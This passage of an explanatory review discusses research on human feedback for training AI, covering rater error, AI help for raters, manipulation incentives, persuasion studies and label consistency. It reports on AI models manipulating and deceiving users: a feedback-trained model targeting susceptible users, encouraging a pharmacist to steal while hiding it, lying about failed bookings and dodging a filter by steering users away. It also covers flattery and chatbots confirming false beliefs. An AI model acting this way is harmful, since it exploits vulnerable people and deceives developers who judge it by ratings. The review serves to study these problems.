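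Dandekar and colleagues also work out how much harm a rater's mistaken beliefs can do. They compare her beliefs with ideal ones, which would lead her to give the labels that produce the best system the training can achieve. Her error on an action is the difference between the value she gives it and the value she would give it if she held the ideal beliefs. The trained system's total score falls short of the best achievable by at most her largest error divided by 1 − γ, where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If her largest error is 2 points, the loss is at most 20 points when γ is 0.9 and at most 200 when γ is 0.99, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks. The basic result assumes noiseless labels and a system that learns a separate choice for every situation.

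In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues varied both how often a system moved at random and how often the rater thought it did. At three of the four levels of randomness they tried, the rater's labels worked best when she was right about the level. The exception was 10 percent, where labels from a rater who thought the system never moved at random worked better than labels from one who was right.

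Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative examples of what the current system does, including failures, before asking for labels, because a developer could otherwise influence the labels by choosing which examples to show. Raters who saw only the car's best drives would label as if it never swerved, and training on their labels would push it towards the cliff road.

### Help from another AI

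If raters can't check an answer themselves, another AI system could help them. Researchers have tried systems that criticise an answer, argue for opposite conclusions or look up evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier results as promising but mixed. For example, one system that wrote critiques of computer code caught more bugs than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the system alone.

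Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had raters judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for the human raters' majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time and the fact-checker 60.5 percent. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

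Different groups of raters then judged the difficult sentences with different parts of the fact-checker's output. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did better when the verdict was right but significantly worse when it was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. Showing raters search results and quotations without a verdict helped most. When the fact-checker was right, this raised individual accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0 percent with the evidence and 61.5 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Showing raters arguments for both verdicts made no clear difference in either case. When raters had the evidence and the division of labour stayed the same, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

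In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and individuals working without help were right 82.7 percent of the time on the full set, up from 75.1 percent. Evidence no longer helped raters significantly with the difficult sentences, and showing them the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers would have to keep adapting the help to the raters' skill.

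In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a similar danger in a larger study covering more kinds of task. They collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was true, whether a model was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was safe. In one condition, Anthropic's Sonnet model gave raters up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order. In another, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Three raters answered each question, and the study used their most common answer.

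People's accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5 percent without help, 61.7 percent with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5 percent with Gemini's. But the set of questions they got right changed a lot. The table shows the Sonnet results per 1,000 questions, of which Sonnet alone would answer 653 correctly.

| | Raters right where Sonnet was right (of 653) | Raters right where Sonnet was wrong (of 347) | Total right |
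|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Sonnet's suggestions | 546 | 71 | 617 |

Raters corrected 36.7% of Sonnet's mistakes without the suggestions and 20.6% with them. The corresponding figures for Gemini's help were 36.2% and 21.8%. If developers use such labels to train a similar model, the lost corrections matter more than the extra agreement, because a label that repeats the model's mistake rewards that mistake.

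Offering alternatives did not solve this. Raters couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top choice, yet when that answer was wrong and another of its suggestions was right, they seldom picked the right one. On a set of questions about whether a model was lying, they picked it only 11 percent of the time. The models' suggestions also made raters worse at recognising unsafe plans. Raters judged 89.7 percent of these plans correctly without suggestions, 81.2 percent with Sonnet's and 84.9 percent with Gemini's.

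Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the differences. The assistants also had no search engine, which may explain why accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions. But Jain and colleagues also found that raters tended to follow a wrong verdict, and that showing them evidence without a verdict avoided this. For future experiments, Shi and colleagues suggest showing raters evidence without a conclusion and asking for their own judgement before they see the AI system's.

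## Systems that change the preferences they are judged by, 2019 to 2026

A persuasive suggestion can change how a rater judges one answer. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a system might gain more by changing what people want. A system rewarded for satisfying people can raise its score by serving their existing preferences better or by giving them preferences that are easier to satisfy.

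Russell's main example was social media algorithms that rank posts and videos by engagement. Such an algorithm gets more clicks from users whose clicks it can predict. Russell suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so an algorithm could get more clicks by moving users towards an extreme. An algorithm that tries things and repeats whatever leads to more clicks could do this without understanding politics and without anyone intending it.

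In simulations, algorithms trained to maximise long-term engagement have learned to shift the tastes of artificial users. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, say it is unclear whether companies' systems have learned harmful strategies of this kind. Experiments on real users have had mixed results. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the X feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days. Showing them fewer posts that attacked the other party warmed their feelings towards it by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The order of a feed can therefore change attitudes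 a little, but neither experiment shows that an algorithm had learned to do this to get more clicks.

### A reward function that can move

Most methods of training AI systems on preferences give each person one fixed reward function. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the system can change a person's reward function. At each step the person is in a "cognitive state", which includes her tastes, beliefs, mood and anything else that affects how she would evaluate the system's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. The system's actions may change the person's circumstances, her cognitive state or both.

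In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he returns to his former self. The table gives his evaluation of each action in each state.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

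Suppose the system's score is the sum of Bob's evaluations at each step, made with the preferences he has at that step. The first conspiracy theory lowers the score by 100 points because the original Bob evaluates it, and each later one raises the score by 100.

| Number of steps | Score for always doing nothing | Score for always showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
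| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

If the interaction lasts three steps or more, the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have refused if the system had asked him first.

Carroll and colleagues say that a training objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy for it makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. If even one best policy did not change that development, the system could get the top score without influencing the person, so there would be no incentive in this sense. The definition also covers changes that are side effects of something else the objective rewards, whereas some earlier definitions counted only cases where the system could gain by controlling the person's reward function directly.

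Bob's case is also normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best according to all the reward functions he could come to have. The original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, while the believing Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing. Someone has to decide which of these preferences the system should serve, and more data about Bob would not settle that, because in the model the developer already knows both reward functions and what causes Bob to switch between them.

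### Whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, two of which (the constrained version and the last one) are their own proposals.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | The system can shape its judge however it likes |
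| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | The system can hold her to wants she would have outgrown, or make her miserable in pursuit of them |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | It can't aim to improve on that path, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not change how she develops | Often the system can only do nothing |
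| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, for the next step only | The system ignores later harm and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen in advance | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could arise, none of which may be worse off than with no system | Often the system can only do nothing |

Standard RLHF most resembles final reward if we treat each piece of text the system writes as a step. The rater judges the answer after reading all of it, when it may already have changed her mind. In Bob's case, this objective favours influence even if there is only one step. If the system shows him a conspiracy theory, the Bob who now believes it gives a rating of 100, and if it does nothing, the original Bob gives 10. The initial penalty of 100 no longer counts because it came from the original Bob, and only the believer's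 rating is used once he has been influenced.

If we treat each complete reply as a step, RLHF looks more like myopic reward, since developers usually train on one reply at a time and ignore the rest of the conversation. Carroll and colleagues present both comparisons as loose. Developers pool labels from many people, and paid raters often judge conversations that someone else had.

A system that maximises a person's initial reward function, ignoring any later change, can't gain by making the person easier to please, but it can keep pursuing what they no longer want. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that maximises his initial reward motivates him to become one. He then finds that he hates the life, but the assistant goes on encouraging him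 to write because his initial reward function still favours it. The same objective would keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he happened to be one when the developer measured his preferences, and would draw him back whenever he stopped being one.

ParetoUD avoids such results by requiring unanimity among the different versions of a person. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would each prefer their own career, but both, along with the undecided Taylor, think either career is better than staying stuck. An assistant may therefore push Taylor towards either career. When the versions disagree more deeply, as with Bob, the assistant can do nothing under this rule.

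Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful in many settings. They remain fairly hopeful because people can help friends whose wants change without having a theory of how to do it. That is a fair point, but a friend usually has other reasons to care how the change turns out and isn't being trained to earn a high rating.

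### Planning further ahead

Training the system to plan no more than two steps ahead would protect Bob, because influencing him benefits the system only from the third step. But some influence brings an immediate benefit, and a short horizon can encourage it. Suppose a clickbait headline earns a news app 3 points and an ordinary headline earns 2, but a user who falls for clickbait loses trust in the app, so the next headline earns nothing. A system that plans one step ahead shows the clickbait, while one that plans two steps ahead shows the ordinary headline, because clickbait would bring its total to 3 points instead of at least 4.

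In these two examples, looking exactly two steps ahead happens to avoid both problems. A real system can influence people in many ways, and each starts or stops being rewarded at a different planning horizon. Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove one kind of influence and introduce another. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube successfully used longer planning to counter clickbait. But a system that plans over weeks can also learn to instill habits that take weeks to form, which a system with a short horizon would never learn to do.

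It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a video service picks one video at a time, always choosing the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It then retrains its predictor on the resulting sessions and repeats the process many times. Carroll and colleagues prove that, if the predictions are accurate enough, the service's choices approach those of a system that plans the whole session.

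### The numbers and the baseline

Carroll and colleagues chose Bob's numbers to make their point, so it matters whether the argument survives other choices. Let c be how much the first influence costs, g the gain from each later step and d the value of each step if the system does nothing. Over H steps, influence pays when −c + g(H − 1) is greater than dH. If g is greater than d, this means

H > (c + g)/(g − d)

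With the original numbers, the right-hand side is 200/90, or about 2.2, so influence scores higher from the third step. If Bob's objection were ten times as strong, it would score higher from the thirteenth. If the objection stayed at 100 but the believer gave each conspiracy theory only 12 points, it would score higher from the fifty-seventh. The numbers affect how long this takes, but influence eventually scores higher whenever the changed person gives a higher average score than the original. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a person with two possible reward functions who can't change back.

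That condition will often fail. A listener who learns a lot about music may become harder to please, so a system optimized for high ratings would have an incentive not to teach her. The same objective could then discourage influence she would have welcomed.

If becoming a conspiracy theorist is really so bad, the original Bob should arguably object more strongly when more steps are at stake. If he set the cost at 1,000 points per step, the system would not turn him into one. Carroll and colleagues point out that the believer could then raise his own numbers to match, and the two Bobs could keep raising them indefinitely.

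A more basic problem is that adding the two Bobs' points assumes they measure the same thing. In another of the paper's examples, a person in her usual state gives 5 points when the system leaves her alone and 0 when it influences her. In her influenced state, she gives 25 and 20. Both versions of her prefer to be left alone. But over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15 points, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25, or 45. The system therefore influences her against the wishes of both versions, because the influenced one gives more points for everything. This could easily happen with ratings, since an enthusiastic user may give everything five stars.

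The argument also needs a baseline, because influence is a difference from what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each system with one that does nothing. Doing nothing is clear enough in Bob's case, but a news feed has to show something. In their clickbait example, they count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. If the default were a feed of the most recent posts, or no feed at all, the same system could count as having a different influence.

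The default isn't neutral either, because relatives, newspapers and advertisers would still influence Bob without the chatbot. As Hayek argued in reply to Galbraith, we learn most of our wants from other people. Developers need the default to measure what difference a system makes, but that doesn't make the preferences Bob would have without the chatbot more truly his own.

### Training on simulated users

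*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would produce such strategies in practice. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. It talked to users played by other language models, which scored its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth a thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process. The table shows what the model learned in four settings when all the users were susceptible.

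| Setting | What the users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | A booking that seemed to go through | To say that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A good first experience with something risky | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
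| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

Most people would not reward that reply, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of users. Susceptible users rated encouragement highly, and the others rated sound advice highly. The model could see notes hinting at whether each user was gullible or independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

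A made-up example shows why such a small group can be enough. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouragement scores 9 with them and 3 with everyone else, while sound advice scores 5 and 8. A model that had to treat everyone alike would average 3.12 with encouragement and 7.94 with sound advice, so training would favour sound advice. A model that can tell the groups apart can average 8.02 by encouraging only the susceptible users. Training would reward that 0.08-point gain, and a developer watching the average would see a slight improvement in user satisfaction.

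In a follow-up where half the users were susceptible, the model learned to target them even when the only difference in the notes was that they liked red and the others liked blue. When the users looked identical at first, the model had to find out who was susceptible by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with the others.

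Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not detect the problem. Adding examples of harmless behaviour to the training data improved the model's scores on these tests but did little to change how it treated susceptible users. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking at all, which was harder to spot.

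These results show that a simple training method can produce a model that finds and exploits a weakness in a small group of users, if the weakness exists. They don't show how many real users would reward such behaviour, or how easily a model could identify those users from their messages. The booking tool failed every time, and the risky activities in the advice setting always went well at first, which the researchers accept is unrealistic. Real thumbs-up ratings are also sparse and erratic, so a signal from 2 percent of users might be too faint to learn from. Williams and colleagues avoided testing real people partly because exposing them to such replies would have been unethical. OpenAI's GPT-4o update the following April did use a reward based on users' ratings, but it seems to have flattered users in general rather than a small group.

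The experiment also did not quite test Russell's argument. Williams and colleagues say their models mostly exploited flaws in how users gave feedback, and they would reserve the word "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in what people value. Conversations in the main experiments lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, where the theory predicts more scope for influence, but the training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase.

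### Persuasion of real people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, on how far chatbots can change real people's opinions. The researchers told 19 AI models to move people towards particular positions on 707 political issues. Conversations changed opinions more than a short written message did. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, more than a third of the effect remained.

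Training or instructing a model to persuade had a much larger effect than using a larger model or adapting the arguments to the individual. Training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent and instructions by as much as 27 percent. The most effective kind of training used a reward model to predict how far each possible reply would shift the person's opinion, and the system sent the reply with the highest prediction. This is close to the worry about RLHF, except that the researchers rewarded the change of mind directly. A chatbot trained on ratings would learn the same skill only if people gave higher ratings after changing their minds.

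The most persuasive models seemed to succeed by filling their replies with factual claims. The researchers checked more than 466,000 claims and found the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. So a model rewarded for persuasion drifted towards making more claims that sounded like evidence, including more false ones.

The size of the effect depended on the subject. Shortly before the 2024 American presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk to a chatbot that argued for one candidate. The chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Voters in those countries may have had less settled views of the candidates, which would fit the evidence that uncertain people are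 easier to persuade, but the elections differed in many other ways.

The participants had agreed to take part in a study and stayed to hear the argument, whereas people at home can close the window. The experiments also measured opinions that people reported on a scale, and a 4-point shift may not change a vote. They show that current systems can shift political opinions when told to. Determining whether ordinary training rewards them for doing so requires knowing how people rate the conversations that influence them.

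### How users rate disempowering conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues, provides some evidence on this from 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The researchers used an AI system to look for conversations that might disempower users, meaning that they might distort users' picture of reality, lead them to value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act in ways that didn't fit their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that others were persecuting him, declare a partner abusive after hearing one side, or write an emotional message that the user sent word for word.

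Severe cases were rare. About 1 conversation in 1,300 had the potential to severely distort a person's picture of reality, about 1 in 2,100 to distort their value judgements, and about 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. The rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,300, a service with 13 million conversations a day would have about 10,000 such cases daily.

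The researchers also looked at conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with more potential for disempowerment got a larger share of positive ratings than usual. The share fell below the usual level when users seemed to have acted on the chatbot's value judgements or scripts, and some of these users wrote that they regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably.

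That pattern roughly matches what Carroll and colleagues' model predicts for final reward. A user who regrets sending a message has learned that the advice was bad, so her later rating can correct the system. Someone who now believes the false story has no such reason to complain, so his rating becomes less informative the more completely the chatbot has misled him.

The evidence is limited because few users rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusual. People in distress may also rate a sympathetic listener highly for reasons unrelated to distortion. The researchers saw only the text, so they couldn't check whether someone's partner really was abusive, or how the user was doing a month later. They found that potentially disempowering conversations had become more common over the previous year, but couldn't say why. The study shows that training on these ratings would tend to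 push a model in the wrong direction, but it doesn't show that such training produced the behaviour.

### Influence that people want

Carroll and colleagues' model treats a new belief and a new taste alike, as changes of cognitive state, partly because the methods developers use can't separate the two. But as with the man and his boiler, a developer has an error to correct only when the change is a false belief. If Bob now wants conspiracy theories because he has accepted false claims, the system could count only what he would want if he knew the truth, and the believer's 100 points would disappear. If he has simply come to enjoy the stories, the points would remain.

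Most of the evidence from real people concerns changed beliefs. Hackenburg's models persuaded people mainly with factual claims, and the false beliefs that Claude users seemed to adopt were about their own lives. Experiments in which an AI system changed what people fundamentally care about are harder to find, perhaps because such changes take longer than a study lasts. For now, the case that training can alter people's tastes rests mainly on theory, simulation and what we know about other influences, such as advertising.

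Judging by true beliefs would also allow useful persuasion. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot, which responded to the evidence each person gave. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A rule against changing people's minds would have forbidden these conversations. The original Bob would presumably have wanted one if he ever came to believe a conspiracy theory, although he might not have wanted it once he believed.

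People also often seek influence on their habits and tastes. A student who takes a literature course hopes to enjoy books that now bore her, and someone who sees a therapist may want to care less about other people's approval. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developer measures a user's preferences at the start, when he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If the developer then trains the chatbot to satisfy those initial preferences as fully as possible, it will encourage the unhealthy patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

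A second example from Carroll and colleagues uses the same numbers as Bob's. An AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. While she is tired, she evaluates a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic, evaluates further nudges at 100, and wants the trainer to keep nudging her even on days when she won't feel like exercising. Many people who think the system should leave Bob alone would think the trainer should nudge Diana. A rule based only on the evaluations can't give both answers, so a developer has to know what the influence consists of and judge whether it is legitimate.

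One natural test of whether a system's influence on someone is acceptable is whether the person asked for it. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later she asks it to forget that instruction and order her a burger. The instruction is good evidence that she wanted help resisting such moments, but she may since have learned that her health is fine, or decided that she would rather enjoy her meals. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction wouldn't have to find out which was true. It could spend the weeks before her request soothing her worries about her health, so that when she ordered the burger she would sincerely give the assistant a high rating.

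## Testing whether raters' labels express stable preferences, 2023 to 2026

A sincere rating like Alice's can mislead a developer because the system shaped the rater's preference. A more basic doubt about many preference labels is whether the rater had a lasting preference at all. Developers usually check labels by measuring how often two people agree. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that, on the labels Anthropic published in 2022, the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

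In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course label 720 pairs from the same set. Two people judged each pair, and each could say they had no preference. The two gave the same answer for 59 percent of the pairs and picked opposite winners for 19 percent. Agreement can be higher on other material, and in *TaP* (2025) it approached 80 percent on a random sample of 300 pairs.

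An agreement rate doesn't show how many labels express a preference. If one answer in each pair is more popular and every rater picks it 75.5 percent of the time, two raters will agree on 0.755² + 0.245², or 63 percent, of the pairs. They would also agree on 63 percent if, as in Converse's model of survey answers, everyone picked the same winner in 26 percent of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest. Every label carries some information in the first case, but about three quarters carry none in the second.

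A single pair of answers can be just as hard to interpret. The table lists three reasons raters might split evenly between A and B, and what we would expect a developer to find by investigating further.

| Why raters split evenly | If they judge the same pair again | If someone slightly improves A |
|---|---|---|
| They find the answers equally good | About half repeat their choice | Most now pick A |
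| They have no opinion and click at random | About half repeat their choice | They still split evenly |
| Two groups firmly disagree | Nearly all repeat their choice | They still split, with the same people on each side |

The Bradley–Terry model gives A and B the same reward in all three cases. This is harmless if raters are indifferent, but it hides disagreement if they firmly prefer different answers. Most public label datasets can't distinguish these cases, because the same person seldom judges the same answers twice.

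### Ratings against comparisons

Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters scored answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the same answers in pairs. Their scores implied the same preference as their comparisons only 60 percent of the time. In 12 percent of cases the two methods gave opposite winners, and in the other 28 percent only one method gave a winner. A rater's scores and comparisons agreed about as often as different raters' comparisons agreed with each other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the methods may measure related but different things.

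They also found that pairs that divided raters under one method usually didn't divide them under the other, and concluded that few pairs are inherently ambiguous. That conclusion is less convincing because, with only two raters for each pair, chance alone could determine which pairs looked contentious.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with less time between the judgements. Their participants talked to four chatbots, then rated and ranked the conversations in the same sitting. Participants ranked first the chatbot they had rated highest 68.8 percent of the time. That is far above the 25 percent expected by chance, but nearly a third of the time, which chatbot won depended on whether the developer used ratings or rankings.

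### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four kinds: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts, and genuine preferences. A measurement artifact occurs when the rater misreads the answer being rated or misunderstands the task. A genuine preference may still be weak.

To distinguish a genuine preference from a missing or constructed one, a developer can ask the same question later, reword it, reverse the order of the answers, or check whether the rater takes the same position on related items. A genuine preference should stay the same across these checks. A rater who gives different answers when the question is repeated unchanged may have no opinion, while one whose answers change with the wording is probably constructing a preference. However, a rater who consistently understands the question in a way the developer didn't intend will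 also pass these tests.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate answer about burying a geocache at 89 and then at 15. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

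The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests in it that they considered equivalent apart from the wording. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

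They also argued that inconsistency biases the overall result. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing inconsistent raters reportedly reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests.

### How far the evidence goes

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the 44 cases can't show how often raters contradict themselves, because the analysis covered only inconsistent ratings. They started with 136 pairs of ratings for very similar prompts. In about half of these pairs the answers were different, so a rater could score them differently without being inconsistent. The 44 cases remained after the researchers required the prompt, answer and model all to match.

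They also report that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56 percent of similar pairs. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that only 20 percent of 683 such pairs conflicted. A count of about 44,000 pairs in an appendix does give 55 percent, but many of those pairs are probably different models' answers to a single prompt, which raters were supposed to tell apart.

Even the greeting's scores could have another explanation. PRISM's raters saw up to four answers at once at the start of a conversation, and the model whose answer scored highest continued it. A rater might give a plain greeting 10 when the other answers are livelier and 100 when they are worse. Her scores would look erratic across conversations even though she ranked the answers sensibly each time. In later turns, raters saw two answers from the same model together, so some of the 44 cases may be identical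 answers shown on one screen, which would not test whether a rater changed her mind.

The classification depends heavily on the subject of the conversation. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about it. They therefore put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that category, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. The person who scored the geocache answer 89 and 15 may not have been paying attention.

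The harm ratings have the advantage that all the raters saw the same requests. But Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar requests. It represents each text as a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are, which detects shared subject matter better than shared meaning. The software found seven pairs, but the researchers say four of them differed in how harmful they were. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the table shows the three that were.

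| Subject of the two requests | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

The average rating for the app hardly changed, although more than a fifth of raters changed their ratings by over 30 points. Their changes cancelled out, as the stable-preference view predicts for random error. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, and adding more raters would not have removed that difference. It may come from the wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues think. But one version mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output, and someone who knows little about reactors could reasonably think ignoring alarms is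 worse.

The claim about filtering is weaker than it sounds. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm, and measured inconsistency by how much each person's scores varied within a theme compared with random groups of requests. This measure doesn't show whether a rater would give the same request the same score twice. Suppose one request asks which household objects are dangerous so that the user can avoid them, and another asks for a method of self-harm. A careful rater might give them 10 and 90 and look inconsistent, while a rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm would look consistent. This could also explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

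The number of reversals is uncertain too. In a simulation that drew five raters at a time, the majority verdict changed on 17 of 150 requests (11 percent) when only the more consistent raters took part, and on 11 when only the less consistent ones did. The published figure may combine the two counts, which total 28, or nearly 19 percent. Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen mostly borderline requests, whose verdicts are easy to reverse. If a request averages 48 among all raters and 54 among the stricter half, its verdict changes from harmless to harmful even though no rater has changed their mind.

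### Swapping a rater's choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu adapted the choice blindness experiments to chatbot answers. He had 50 people recruited online each compare 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. After some choices, a new page displayed the selected answer and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page instead displayed the rejected answer under a heading that presented it as the participant's choice.

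Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so they missed 91 percent. One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's name "the morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Participants who missed a swap may still have had a real preference for their original choice. Wu had language models compare each justification with both answers. Among the missed swaps, 69 justifications matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, 42 matched the swapped answer, and 71 were too vague to trace. The original choice therefore accounted for 62 percent of the traceable justifications. The participants who described their original choice apparently remembered something they had liked and didn't check it against the page. Others may have noticed the swap but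 said nothing. Including responses to the questionnaire at the end, 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

The swap also came after the choice, whereas in ordinary labelling the software records the click and nobody reverses it. The experiment therefore shows that asking raters to confirm their choices would be a poor way to catch mistakes in the records, not that 91 percent of labels are wrong. To find out whether the click expressed a lasting preference, Wu would have had to show people the same pair again, which he leaves to future research.

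*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether raters repeat their choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal information about them, and the other without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

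| First judgement | Comparisons | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 75 | 68.0% |

Someone who switched to "about the same" counted as not repeating their choice, so fewer than 32 percent may have reversed it. The stable-preference view would predict the difference between strong and weak preferences, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. Even so, after three days people did not repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences, although they were judging answers to their own questions.

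Raters may be more consistent in other judgements. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people used a five-point scale to rate how similar two answers were, and nobody's second rating differed from their first by more than one point. But raters can judge similarity without deciding which answer they want.

### AI judges and corrupted labels

Some developers replace human raters with AI judges, so Wu tested fifteen language models, many of them small or since replaced by newer versions. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six in 4 to 33 percent.

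The models could detect the error by rereading their own reasons. When Wu had them first give only a letter and no reasons, four became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Others still caught nearly every error, perhaps by rereading the two answers.

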